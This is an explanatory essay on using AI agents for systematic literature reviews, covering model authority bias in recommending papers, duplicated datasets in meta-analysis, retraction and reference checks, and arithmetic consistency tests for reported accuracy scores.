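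Models may recommend famous papers because those papers are better, so Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) separated fame from content in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*. They gave eight models 250 computer science questions, each with ten candidate papers, and asked for the best paper. Then they swapped the authors, journals and citation counts between prestigious and obscure papers, kept the titles and abstracts the same, and asked again. The recommendation changed in 39.2% of cases, and in 22% to 27% for the three strongest models.

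Some of those changes may be random, because a model can answer the same question differently twice. A second comparison is more convincing. The most prestigious papers made up 30% of the candidates but received 52.1% of the recommendations. After the swap, the same papers received only 32.5%.

This bias could lead a model reviewing the literature to rank a new templated paper in an obscure journal lower, along with every careful study published there. But once a templated paper has collected citations, the model could favour it over a better study that few people have cited. The 86 reviews that cited models built on Kaggle's stroke and diabetes tables have made those models look more established.

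Telling a model to ignore prestige helps only partly. The firmest instruction lowered the share of changed recommendations from 44.2% to 31.4%, while a milder one slightly raised it for the three strongest models. The share of explanations that mentioned prestige fell further, from 31.6% to 7.6%, so a user who read only the explanations would think the problem was nearly solved. Developers can avoid the problem more simply by withholding journal names and citation counts until the model has ranked the papers.

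Different models tend to cite the same papers. For *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 120 real papers on one topic, replaced the authors' names with invented ones and hid the citation counts. Eleven models from three companies each saw random sets of 30 papers and could cite at most ten from each set. Without any preferences, the tenth of the papers that the models cited most would have received 15.6% of the citations. It received between 23.3% and 30.2%, and the models largely agreed on which papers to favour. Even the best mixture of models removed less than half of the excess over 15.6%.

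Eight human experts who did part of the same task showed no shared preference, although one of them did most of the experts' work. Nobody measured the papers' quality, so the models may have selected them because they were good. But three models selecting the same study is much weaker support than three independent recommendations. If the models share a preference for templated papers, adding another model won't correct it.

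### Screening and extraction

Screening means comparing each paper with written criteria, such as "uses machine learning to predict stroke and reports accuracy". A templated paper's abstract usually meets them all. Requiring peer review doesn't keep templated papers out either. The GRADE Working Group's *Do you Know Where Your Data are Coming From?* (2026), a blog post for people who assess medical evidence, warns that mass-produced health papers are passing peer review and appearing in the indexes that reviewers search.

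The post recommends treating formulaic titles, implausibly large effects, missing study plans and failure to correct for multiple tests as warning signs. In 2025, 69% of papers using CDC WONDER, a US database of public health statistics, had "trends" in the title, up from 20% in 2022. An honest study of trends would also have the word in its title, so a title can justify a closer look but not exclusion.

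The choice of papers can determine what a review concludes, even when the same model writes it. Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026), in *Writing literature reviews with AI*, started with 280 papers on changing food systems. A language model wrote a mainstream, technocratic review from its own selection of papers, and a critical review that paid attention to power from the researchers' selection. Nobody had asked for either slant, and the two selections overlapped by only 20%. This was one comparison on one topic, but it shows that readers can't tell from a well-written review what a different selection would have produced.

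Extraction can go wrong even when the model copies everything correctly. Many papers use "prediction" for recognising a disease that the patient already has. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* therefore classified 169 studies by when the measurements and the diagnosis were made, rather than by their use of the word. It found that 122 (72%) recognised existing disease, only 46 (27%) forecast a later event, and one was unclear. An agent that relies on the abstracts would put nearly all of them into one table of "prediction accuracy".

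The most important thing to extract is which data a study used, and authors often obscure it. Two of the papers on Kaggle's stroke table credited clinics in Bangladesh, so a model that copies the stated source will record a new group of patients. The table's size is harder to disguise. Papers usually report 5,110 records, or 4,909 if the team dropped those without a body mass index. If an agent extracts the number of records, the number of positive cases and the list of columns from every paper, it can find studies that use the same data under different names. It should record a missing source as "not reported" rather than guess.

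### How many studies are they worth?

Researchers often combine studies' numerical results in a meta-analysis, which takes a weighted average of them. The average usually comes with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true value in 95% of repetitions if the assumptions hold. One of the usual assumptions is that the studies' errors are independent. If they are, overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel out, and the average gets more precise as studies are added.

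Studies of the same patients share many of their errors. If the patients happen to be unusually easy to diagnose, every team will report too high a score. Suppose that *n* studies are equally precise, that σ² is the variance of each study's error, and that *r* is the correlation between the errors of any two studies. The variance of their average is then

variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

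With *m* independent studies, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of studies, which is how many independent studies the set is worth as evidence:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Take 125 studies, as many as Gibson and colleagues found on the two Kaggle tables, and suppose for simplicity that all of them used one table. If the correlation is 0.9, they are worth

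125 / (1 + 124 × 0.9) = 125 / 112.6 = 1.1 independent studies

If the correlation r between results is 0.2, the 125 papers carry as much information as 125 / 25.8 = 4.8 independent ones. More papers on the same table would barely help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 5 here. A meta-analysis that treats the 125 as independent would make its confidence interval about 5.1 times too narrow at this correlation, and about 10.6 times too narrow at a correlation of 0.9.

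Reviewers can't determine from the papers how strongly results on the same dataset are correlated. They can calculate the result for several plausible correlations, or assume full correlation and count each dataset once. Counting each dataset once discards a little information, since different teams do try different models, but it prevents a popular dataset from dominating the result.

The formula also assumes that the errors are centred on the truth. If somebody invented the patients, 125 studies of them provide less evidence than one study of real people.

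#### Averaging keeps the bias

Collecting studies of different patients solves the problem of shared errors but not that of selected results. Suppose that each paper tests ten equally good methods on its own 500 patients and reports the best score. The methods are right 90% of the time, but because of the best-of-ten bias, the average reported score is about 92.1%. A meta-analysis of such papers would on average give these results:

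| Papers combined | Average accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.1% | 89.7% to 94.4% |
| 5 | 92.1% | 91.0% to 93.1% |
| 25 | 92.1% | 91.6% to 92.5% |
| 125 | 92.1% | 91.9% to 92.3% |

A single paper's interval still includes the true 90%. With five papers it no longer does, and every further paper makes the wrong answer look more certain. The expected squared error shows why:

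expected squared error = bias² + σ² / effective number

Including more studies reduces the error that is independent between papers, but not the bias they share. Leaked test data and weak baselines also add to this bias, because they push results in the same direction from paper to paper. A reviewer can reduce it only by excluding such studies or correcting their results.

### Grouping studies by dataset

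The kidney-disease review shows how to handle repeated data. It recorded where each of its 169 studies got its patient data. Sixty studies, more than a third, used the same public benchmark of 400 cases or a direct copy of it, and another ten used other public benchmarks.

The grouping showed what an average would have hidden: all 70 benchmark studies classified people by their current condition, and none predicted future disease. They therefore can't be used to judge whether a program can warn patients before they fall ill, although they include several of the near-perfect scores. The studies that did predict future disease mostly reported lower scores, and some of their programs were less accurate in new places. In one study, the AUC fell from 0.93 on the original patients to 0.85 elsewhere.

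The review does not include a meta-analysis because the studies differed too much in their patients, outcomes and measures. It describes each kind of task separately and warns that many papers with near-perfect accuracy on one benchmark don't confirm each other. It also does not claim that any paper inflated its score just because the score was high. The search covered only one database, Scopus, so it may have missed relevant studies, but a few more papers on the same 400 cases would not change the conclusion.

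An agent can follow the same procedure. It should report "60 papers on one dataset of 400 people" instead of "60 studies", and give the results for each dataset separately before combining them.

### Retracted studies in pooled results

Medicine has the best evidence on how much unreliable studies change a combined result. In the VITALITY study (*BMJ*, 2025), Xu and colleagues searched for reviews that had included any of 1,330 retracted clinical trials in a meta-analysis, then recalculated 3,902 meta-analyses without those trials. Removing the trials changed the direction of the effect (for example, from benefit to harm) in 8.4% of the meta-analyses, its statistical significance in 16.0%, and its size by more than half in 15.7%. Meta-analyses of few studies were the most vulnerable. Clinical guidelines had also used evidence from the distorted reviews, in 157 cases.

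Most of the recalculated results therefore held up, and the percentages apply only to meta-analyses known to contain a retracted trial. But a doctor reading one of these reviews would have had no way to tell whether its result would hold up without the retracted trial. Many of the retractions came after the review, when it was too late to exclude the trial. A review needs another check for retractions just before publication, and further checks for as long as people rely on it.

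AI research tools have been slow to adopt even the first check. In 2025, *MIT Technology Review* asked four of them questions based on 21 retracted papers. Elicit cited 5 of the papers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, and none mentioned a retraction. After Consensus added better retraction data, it cited only 5. These tools have changed since, but Consensus's improvement shows that much of the problem came from the data the tool looked up rather than the language model.

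Excluding retracted papers is not enough in a field where journals have retracted few of the bad ones. In July 2026, this filter would still have left 118 of the 125 Kaggle studies. For clinical trials, reviewers can use INSPECT-SR, a checklist Wilkinson and colleagues designed for judging whether a trial is trustworthy enough to include. It covers notices published after the paper, the trial's conduct and oversight, the text and figures, and discrepancies in the results. Reviewers judge the trial on all of these and don't have to prove misconduct.

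Much of the checklist would suit machine-learning papers, since they can also lack ethical approval or report impossible numbers. But it was written for randomised trials, which have no training and test sets. A reviewer of machine-learning studies would have to add questions about data leakage and the baseline.

### Surveys that cite surveys

A finished review becomes a source for other reviews. Computer scientists usually call reviews surveys, and language models have made them very quick to write. In *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025) found 10,063 computer-science papers on arXiv from 2020 to 2024 with words like "survey" or "review" in the title. The number rose every year, and it rose faster from around 2022. In roughly one month, they saw more than five reviews of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting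 AI models to other software.

Lin and colleagues examined ten surveys on one machine-learning topic and found that the surveys shared 60–70% of their references with each other on average. They don't consider this overlap proof of AI writing, and careful surveys of the same topic would also share the standard works. They fear that poor surveys will start citing each other until readers take them for authorities, but they didn't measure whether this is happening.

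Alemohammad and colleagues simulated something similar. They had eight models write short reviews and position papers, added these to the collection of 120 real papers, and repeated the process with the larger collection. After eleven rounds, the real papers made up 8.3% of the collection (120 of 1,440) and received 15.6% of the citations.

The models still cited each real paper almost twice as often as they would have by chance. The real papers lost most of their share because the AI-written ones outnumbered them. The simulation exaggerates how fast this would happen, because it added no new research and gave every paper an equal chance of being seen. But it shows that AI-written surveys can displace original work even when models are more likely to cite an original paper than an AI-written one.

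An agent risks counting one result several times. If a stroke paper reports 98% accuracy, a survey repeats the figure and a second survey cites the first, a search will find three documents that agree but only one measurement. An agent should therefore trace every number to the study that produced it, and use surveys only to find studies. arXiv's requirement of peer review for computer-science surveys may reduce their number, but a reviewer who checks the prose and the reference list won't necessarily notice that twelve of the cited studies used the same data table.

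### The case for automation

Reviews done by hand have serious faults too. They take so long that some are out of date when they appear, and tired reviewers overlook studies. People also tend to cite researchers they know. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) measured how closely authors were linked by co-authorship to the people they cited, and found that these links explain part of the difference between human reference lists and automated searches. When an AI system's list differs from a human's, it may therefore include papers that the human should have cited.

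The strongest results for automation come from otto-SR, a system that Cao and colleagues described in 2025. In screening, it found 96.7% of the studies that belonged in a review, compared with 81.7% for the usual procedure with two human reviewers, and was about equally good at excluding the rest. It extracted data with 93.1% accuracy, compared with 79.7% for people. They also used it to repeat and update 12 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation known for rigorous medical reviews. This took two days, and they estimate that the same work would normally take about 12 person-years. The system found a median of two eligible studies per review that the original reviewers had probably missed.

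Its developers ran these tests themselves on medical reviews, where papers have a fairly standard structure. Lahlou and colleagues, who work in social science, found that AI widened their coverage but saved less time than they expected, because they had to know the literature well to notice the model's mistakes. They call leaving the whole job to the AI a recipe for disaster.

Scores for screening and extraction also measure how well a system applies the criteria and reproduces what the papers report, not whether the reported results are correct. If a paper reports 98% accuracy because of leaked test data, a system that copies "98%" into its table has extracted the figure correctly. Better extraction therefore does not protect against templated papers, and a wider search will find more of them.

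The time saved could go to work that human reviewers usually skip. A language model could collect from thousands of papers the same details that the kidney-disease reviewers recorded, and suggest which papers share a dataset. A person could then check each group by comparing the numbers of records and the columns.

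## Checking a result from the paper alone

Before an agent copies a paper's reported accuracy into a review, it can check the number in six ways without the authors' code. The quickest checks come first, because finding a retraction may make the arithmetic unnecessary. The exception is surface signs such as odd wording, which are quick to spot but come last because they are the weakest evidence and the easiest to misuse. These checks can prove that something in the paper is wrong, but not that the result is right.

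### Retractions, corrections and comments

Most journal articles have a DOI, a permanent identifier that a program can look up in seconds. An agent should use it to check several databases for a retraction, since one can miss it. *Retractions Revisited* (Markowitz, 2026), a study of the wording of fraudulent papers, collected retractions of papers published since 2013. It took 23,647 with PubMed numbers from Retraction Watch's database, 6,045 more from PubMed itself, and another 20,044 from Crossref, where publishers register their articles. The lists may overlap more than these counts suggest, because some of the Crossref retractions may be in Retraction Watch's database without a PubMed number.

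The reason for a retraction matters too. After removing duplicates, Markowitz had 43,261 retracted papers but notices for only 16,663 of them. Language models classified 1,540 of those retractions (9%) as fraud. The rest had other reasons, such as honest error or plagiarism, or no clear reason. A retraction therefore shows only that the journal no longer stands behind the paper. If the notice cites unverifiable data, a reader should discard the result, but if it cites an authorship dispute, the numbers may still be right. Corrections need the same attention, because the paper stays in print and an agent may copy the old number.

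Comments on PubPeer can appear long before a journal acts. Almost anyone can post there, so a comment's reliability depends on the evidence it gives, which the reader can usually check.

Finding nothing in any of these places is weak evidence that a paper is sound. Destefanis and colleagues tried to get their two garbled bug-prediction papers retracted, but the only result they could report was that Scopus, a large index of research, had stopped covering one of the journals. Other researchers had already cited both papers. Most of the studies built on Kaggle's stroke and diabetes tables have not been retracted either.

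### References

A reader needs to check only the references that the result depends on. These are usually the sources for the data, the baseline's score and the definition of the outcome. For each one, the reader looks up the DOI, checks that the title and authors match the reference, and finds the cited number or statement in the source.

Programs can do the first part of this for a whole reference list, but they raise many false alarms. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (July 2026), Badalova and Mayr compared five free tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked them all by hand and found problems with 33, including wrong titles, mismatched authors, faulty DOIs and works that nobody could find.

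| Tool | Faulty references caught, of 33 | Good references wrongly flagged, of 71 | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

HalRef flagged 73% of the faulty references and 75% of the good ones, so its flags did not help tell them apart on this test. It is designed for the layout of one family of conferences, which may explain the result. The other four tools did better than chance, but about half of their flags were wrong. Badalova and Mayr blame garbled text from PDFs, incomplete catalogues and inconsistent matching. Their test is small, and 26 of the 33 faulty references came from one document, so the ranking could change on other papers.

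Flags are even less reliable in an ordinary paper, which has far fewer faulty references than these documents. If one of 50 references is faulty, Hallucinator would probably catch it, but at the rate in the table it would also flag about 19 of the 49 good ones. Most papers have no invented references. Badalova and Mayr summarise an audit in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues, which found at least one in about 1 of every 277 biomedical papers from early 2026. The audit used a stricter test that a person can easily repeat. It counted a reference as fabricated only if its DOI or PubMed number led to a different work and its title was missing from the major databases.

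A reference that fails this test almost certainly doesn't exist as cited. If it was the only source for the dataset or the baseline, the claim that depends on it has no support, but if it was one of six citations in the introduction, the experiment may be unaffected. A reference that passes may still not support the sentence that cites it. All five tools compare only bibliographic details, so somebody has to read the source to check.

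### The dataset's collector

The next step is to trace the data to the people who collected them. The reader should find the name of a person or institution, a description of the patients, and the number of cases in each class, which is also needed for the arithmetic.

One dataset that passes easily contains recordings of electrical activity in the womb, which researchers use to predict premature birth. Fele-Žorž and colleagues released it in 2008 on PhysioNet, an archive of medical signals. It has one recording from each of 300 pregnancies, 262 of which ended at term and 38 early. The documentation covers the position of the electrodes, the week of pregnancy and the mother's age and weight.

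Knowing who collected a dataset, even with a record as excellent as this one, does not guarantee sound research. In *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020) found 24 machine-learning studies that used the recordings and considered the evaluation sound in only three. Eight had tested on a selected part of the data, two had cut recordings into segments that could land in both training and test sets, and eleven appeared to have oversampled before splitting the data.

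Readers often can't find the data or code behind a result. Of the 101 bug-prediction papers that Destefanis and colleagues audited, 67 linked to their data or identified them precisely, but 24 of these had at least one broken link. Only 19 linked to their code. A broken link is no evidence of dishonesty, since websites disappear. Failing to share data is a slightly worse sign. In Markowitz's comparison, the odds of sharing data for papers retracted for fraud were about 0.37 times those for genuine papers. But many honest authors can't share their data because their patients never agreed to it.

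If a reader can't find out who collected the data, the patients may be real, but nobody has shown which people the result applies to. It is more serious if the collector's description of the data contradicts the paper's, because then the paper is wrong about its own data, as were the deception studies that reported brain recordings from a dataset that had none.

### The arithmetic

Suppose a paper reports 95.7% accuracy from a single run on 100 test cases. Each case is worth exactly one percentage point, so 95 right answers give 95%, 96 give 96%, and no result gives 95.7%. In general, a score *r* on *n* cases is possible only if there is a whole number *k* such that

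|k/n − r| ≤ ε

where ε is half a unit of the last printed decimal, or 0.0005 for 95.7%. Psychologists use the same idea to check averages and call it the GRIM test. According to Shepperd, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments*, its inventors, Brown and Heathers, found an impossible average in 36 of the 71 psychology papers they could test.

A failure proves that the score and the description don't match, but it doesn't show which is wrong. The authors may have averaged ten runs, with 957 right answers out of 1,000 in total, or left out some cases, or mistyped a digit. The check doesn't work on test sets of 1,000 cases or more if the score has one decimal, because every such percentage is possible.

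Another quick check uses three scores at once. If π is the share of positive cases in the test set, then

accuracy = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity

Accuracy is a weighted average of the other two, so it has to lie between them. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, give the example of 95% accuracy with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 92%, which is impossible on a single test set. A reader can also solve the equation for the share of positive cases:

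π = (accuracy − specificity) / (sensitivity − specificity)

One of the suspect papers on premature birth reported an accuracy of 94.47%, a sensitivity of 91.39% and a specificity of 97.33%. The formula gives (0.9447 − 0.9733) / (0.9139 − 0.9733) = 0.48, which implies that about 48% of the test cases were early births. In the real recordings, 13% are. The authors had used oversampling to raise the number of early births from 38 to 244, which would make them 48% of the total. They didn't make clear whether the test set included the extra cases, but their scores suggest that it did.

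This shortcut is exact only for scores from one test set, and the scores here were averages over five folds. It also fails when sensitivity and specificity are close. For example, allowing for rounding, an accuracy of 90% with a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 90% is compatible with any mix of cases.

#### Searching for a table that fits

Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, turned such checks into a general consistency test, which is a calculation of whether the reported scores could have come from the described experiment at all. Every score from a yes-or-no test comes from the four counts in the confusion matrix. Once the numbers of positive and negative cases are known, only two of these counts are free, the true positives (TP) and the true negatives (TN). The test works as follows:

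1. Take the number of positive cases *p* and negative cases *n* from the paper or the dataset.
2. List every possible pair of whole numbers, with TP from 0 to *p* and TN from 0 to *n*.
3. Calculate all the reported scores for each pair, and keep the pair if every score matches the printed value within rounding.
4. If no pair is left, the scores can't have come from this test set.

Fazekas and Kovács use an example with 1,000 positive and 6,000 negative cases, which allows about six million pairs of TP and TN values. To avoid checking every pair, they go through only the 1,001 possible values of TP. For each value, they solve each score's formula for TN to get a range, then check whether all the ranges share a whole number. This is fast enough for test sets with millions of cases.

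The scores in their example are an accuracy of 0.6801, an F1 of 0.4004 and a negative predictive value of 0.9401. Negative predictive value is the share of the model's negative answers that are right, TN / (TN + FN). They allow an error of 0.0001 in each score, in case digits were cut off instead of rounded. They report that two pairs of true positive and true negative counts fit the scores, both with 743 true positives and with either 4,031 or 4,032 true negatives. If the accuracy is changed to 0.6811, no pair fits.

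Anyone who repeats the calculation will find a misprint. With 743 true positives and 4,031 true negatives, the accuracy is 4,774/7,000 = 0.6820, not 0.6801. No pair fits the scores as printed. The intended accuracy was almost certainly 0.6821, which leaves exactly the two pairs they list. For 743 true positives, the ranges are then:

| Score | True negatives it allows |
|---|---|
| Accuracy 0.6821 | 4,031.0 to 4,032.4 |
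| Negative predictive value 0.9401 | 4,026.3 to 4,040.7 |
| F1 0.4004 | 4,030.8 to 4,032.6 |

The only whole numbers in all three ranges are 4,031 and 4,032. One wrong digit makes the printed scores impossible, although the method and the rest of the example are sound. The test is therefore sensitive enough to catch a single misprint, but a failure establishes little about the cause.

The test is stronger when scores are reported to more decimals. Baygin and colleagues give the example of a test set with 100 positive and 900 negative cases, an accuracy of 0.89, a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. Nine pairs of true-positive and true-negative counts fit these scores, but only one fits when the same scores have four decimals. With enough decimals, the test can catch errors that look plausible to a reader. On 50 positive and 150 negative cases, for example, a sensitivity of 0.8400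 and a specificity of 0.9400 require an accuracy of 0.9150, so a reported accuracy of 0.9133 is impossible.

Readers can use the free package *mlscorecheck* (Kovács and Fazekas, 2023) instead of programming these checks themselves. It covers 20 common scores and has ready-made tests for ten public medical datasets. The user has to enter the right experimental set-up, and the version described in the 2023 paper did not yet support repeated random splits.

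#### Averages over folds

In cross-validation, authors usually calculate the scores for each fold and report the averages. Each fold has its own TP and TN, so the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of folds. Five folds with ten positive and ten negative cases each have more than ten billion combinations. A normal dataset has far too many to try them all.

Fazekas and Kovács use integer programming instead, a family of methods for finding whole numbers that satisfy a set of linear conditions without trying every combination. For *k* folds, the condition for sensitivity is

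r − ε ≤ (TP₁/p₁ + TP₂/p₂ + … + TPₖ/pₖ) / k ≤ r + ε

The numbers of positive cases in the folds, p₁ to pₖ, are fixed, so the expression is a weighted sum of the unknown counts. The same is true of specificity, accuracy and balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity). But precision and F1 have unknown counts in both the numerator and the denominator, so the method can't test their averages.

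The reader also needs to know how the cases were spread over the folds. If every fold has the same mix of cases (stratification), the numbers in each fold follow from the size of the dataset. Otherwise the program has to try every possible arrangement. For the paper on premature birth, there were 918 ways to spread 38 early and 262 term births over five folds, and the reported scores were impossible in all of them. When Fazekas and Kovács assumed 244 early births instead, the program soon found an arrangement that fitted the scores.

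That arrangement is very uneven, with one early birth in one fold and 100 in another, so it shows only that the scores are possible with oversampled test data. The failure with the real recordings is much stronger evidence, because it covers every way of dividing them. It also agrees with the earlier, more laborious work of Vandewiele and colleagues, who rebuilt the methods of all eleven suspect papers using more than fifty different measurements of the signals and traced the near-perfect scores to oversampling before the split.

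#### How often papers fail

The largest application concerns programs that trace blood vessels in photographs of the retina. Most papers use the same 20 test images, so their scores ought to be comparable. The useful part of each image is a circle, and the dark area around it makes up about 30% of the pixels. A program can easily label that area as "no vessel". If it is 94% accurate inside the circle, including the dark area raises its accuracy to

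0.7 × 94% + 0.3 × 100% = 95.8%

Few authors specified whether they had counted the pixels in the dark area. Fazekas and Kovács tested the scores in more than 100 papers against both possibilities. About 30% of the scores fitted neither. Each of the others fitted only one, so the test showed which pixels the authors had counted. Most of the papers had ranked methods by scores that weren't comparable, so a method could rank higher simply because its authors had counted the dark area.

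They also tested seven of the ten most cited papers in a survey on classifying skin lesions, since the other three couldn't be tested. Two papers had no inconsistencies, and three had a few that were possibly typing errors. The remaining two had more serious problems. One reported accuracies above both sensitivity and specificity. The other used an unusual weighting that made its "sensitivity" identical to its accuracy. Other authors had copied such scores into their own comparisons.

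Shepperd and colleagues used an older tool to check 2,456 results from 49 papers on predicting software bugs. They found 262 inconsistent results (11%) across 16 of the papers, and another 715 results (29%) lacked the information needed for a check. Fazekas and Kovács warn that the older tool doesn't account for averaging over folds and can flag valid results as inconsistent, so the true number of inconsistent results may be lower.

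Baygin and colleagues demonstrate such a false alarm. They tested correct averages over five folds as if they came from one test set, and the program reported an inconsistency. They recommend recording a result as "not assessable" when the paper doesn't contain enough information, and they stress that an inconsistent report doesn't prove an error in the experiment. If a paper doesn't explain how its scores were averaged, a reader should try both ways and call the scores inconsistent only if both fail.

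Passing the check means only that the scores could have come from the described test set. A model evaluated on leaked test data still produces a valid confusion matrix, so its scores can pass. The check can detect oversampling only when it changes the number of test cases or their mix of classes.

### The size of the gain

The next question is whether the claimed improvement is larger than chance would produce. The standard error gives a rough idea, and a 95% confidence interval makes the uncertainty easier to see. Baygin and colleagues calculate intervals for an accuracy of 95% on test sets of different sizes:

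| Test cases | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 40 | 83.5% to 98.6% |
| 400 | 92.4% to 96.7% |
| 4,000 | 94.3% to 95.6% |

A test set needs 480 cases to measure an accuracy of 95% to within two percentage points, and 1,840 to measure it to within one.

These intervals are too wide for comparing two methods on the same test set, because hard cases lower both scores. Only the cases that one method gets right and the other gets wrong can separate them. McNemar's test treats these cases like coin flips. If the two methods are equally good, each such case is equally likely to favour either. If all *d* of them favour the same method, the probability of so one-sided a result is

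p = 2 × 0.5^d

When a paper compares two models on the same test cases, a reader can find the better model's lead by multiplying the gain in accuracy by the number of cases. The lowest p-value a two-sided exact sign test can give is 6.25% for a lead of five cases and 3.1% for a lead of six. A lead of five cases or fewer therefore can't meet the usual 5% standard, whatever the individual answers were.

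One of the three studies of premature birth that Vandewiele and colleagues considered sound reported 89% accuracy on 138 recordings. They point out that always predicting a birth at term would score 86% on the same recordings. The model classified only four or five more recordings correctly, too few to rule out luck.

When the lead is larger, the score table alone doesn't show whether it is statistically significant. On a test set of 300 images, the specimen autism paper's hybrid would have beaten ResNet152 by seven images. If it corrected seven of ResNet152's mistakes and made no new ones, p is 1.6%. If it corrected 17 and made 10 new ones, the lead is still seven, but p is 25%. The paper could resolve this by reporting how many mistakes the hybrid corrected and how many new ones it made.

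Readers should also count people, not images or segments. In another of Baygin and colleagues' constructed examples, a model classifies 700 segments of recordings from ten people with 85.7% accuracy. Treating the segments as independent gives an interval of 82.9% to 88.1%. Accounting for their coming from only ten people widens it to 67.7% to 91.6%.

A gain that fails this check may be real, but the paper doesn't provide good evidence for it. If the gain passes, it probably isn't due to chance in a single comparison, but it could still be the best result from many tries, or come from leaked data or a weak baseline.

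### Odd wording and formulaic titles

Tortured phrases are garbled synonyms, such as "flag to commotion" for "signal to noise". They usually come from software that rewords copied text to get it past plagiarism checks. The Problematic Paper Screener, a program by Guillaume Cabanac and colleagues, searches the literature for known examples. *Identifying fabricated networks within authorship-for-sale enterprises* describes how volunteers investigate the flagged papers and post their findings on PubPeer.

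The volunteers are essential because the program can't distinguish a paper that uses a tortured phrase from one that quotes it. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025), an essay about such papers, quotes so many of these phrases that its author expected the program to flag it too. Programs that look for unusual wording in general can also flag legitimate text. In *Semantic Reconstruction of Adversarial Plagiarism* (2025), a strict threshold flagged "eigenvalue decomposition", an ordinary term in mathematics, while a lenient one missed many garbled phrases.

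A paper full of tortured phrases was almost certainly reworded by software, and its authors evidently didn't read it carefully, which is a good reason not to rely on it. A single odd phrase is much weaker evidence. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* says firmly that these phrases don't come from people writing in a second language, but *Identifying fabricated networks within authorship-for-sale enterprises* says a few may.

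Normal wording is little reassurance, because language models can now reword text without garbling it. Lists of known garbled phrases also miss new ones. Destefanis and colleagues found two garbled papers by reading 101. The Screener found only nine more among the 7,375 search results from which they had drawn their sample, although many of those papers were about other subjects.

A formulaic title is most useful as a search query. Searching for its dataset and outcome without the model's name may turn up a dozen papers on the same data. Finding them shows how little the paper adds, but not whether its result is wrong.

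#### Can the language give away a fraud?

A more ambitious idea is that people write differently about research they have made up. In October 2026, Markowitz tested this on 800 papers retracted for fraud and 800 that were not retracted, matched by journal and year and nearly always by topic. An earlier study by Markowitz and Hancock had found that fraudulent papers were more obscure, with more jargon, abstract language and causal words, fewer positive words, and harder-to-read text.

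Four of these five differences appeared again. The exception was readability, where the fraudulent papers were easier to read. Markowitz suggests that paper mills may now write in a simple, formulaic way, but calls this speculative. The fraudulent papers also had fewer adjectives, possibly because people who invent an experiment have fewer details to describe. The difference in adjectives statistically accounted for 86% of the difference in obscurity.

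The overall difference was small, at 0.27 standard deviations. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen fraudulent paper would be more obscure than a randomly chosen genuine one about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A model using the five features classified 60.7% of the papers correctly. A model using more than 100 language features classified 71.6% correctly, with a sensitivity of 75.1% and a specificity of 68.0%.

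Half of the papers in this test were fraudulent. Suppose an editor used the larger model on 1,000 papers of which 50 are fraudulent:

- It would flag 0.751 × 50 = 38 of the fraudulent papers.
- It would also flag 0.32 × 950 = 304 of the genuine ones.

Eight out of nine flagged authors would be innocent. Markowitz warns that these accuracies are too low to identify fraud in new papers, and that language analysis can complement an investigation but not replace it. The study also covers mainly biomedical papers, so its figures may not apply to machine learning.

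A false accusation can damage a career, and one based on style is almost impossible to answer because nothing about a paper's style can disprove fraud. If a reader points out that the accuracy is higher than both sensitivity and specificity, the authors can publish the confusion matrix or correct a typing error. Shepperd and colleagues planned to contact the authors whose papers had failed their checks, and urged civility because everyone makes mistakes. An agent's report should also describe the inconsistency without guessing at motive. Style shouldn't count against a paper that has passed the other checks. At most, it can help an editor decide which papers to check first.

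### A forgery that passes

A careful forger can get through all six checks in an afternoon. The forger picks a public dataset with a known collector and copies its description accurately, then finds real references with a search engine and uses a language model to write clear prose about them. Next, the forger invents a confusion matrix and calculates the scores from it. If the test set has 150 sick and 150 healthy people, and the method classifies 143 of the sick and 139 of the healthy correctly, the accuracy is 94.0%, the sensitivity 95.3%, the specificity 92.7% and the F1 0.94. These scores will pass any consistency test because they all come from one table. With a baseline of 88%, the new method leads by 18 cases. The paper is new, so nobody has commented on it or retracted it.

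An honest author whose test data leaked into the training data can produce the same numbers. To distinguish either paper from a sound one, a reader needs the code, the training and test split, and the model's prediction for each person.

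## Deciding what to re-run, and re-running it

Re-running a paper means executing its method again, from its code or its description, to see whether the result is the same. This can expose data leaks and faked results that pass every check on the paper itself, but it takes computing time, and somebody has to set it up and judge the outcome. An agent that has found 200 papers can't re-run them all, so it needs a rule for choosing.

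### How much a reported gain should change a belief

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change the probability of a claim. It is simplest to state in odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25.

odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability.

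The numbers in this example are invented. Before reading a paper, an agent gives a 20% chance that the new method is really better than its baseline. Papers of this kind report a gain 90% of the time if the method is better and 50% of the time if it isn't. The paper reports a gain, so

odds afterwards = 0.25 × 0.90/0.50 = 0.45, which is a probability of 31%

The paper raises the agent's belief by only 11 points, because authors with a useless method would so often have reported a gain too.

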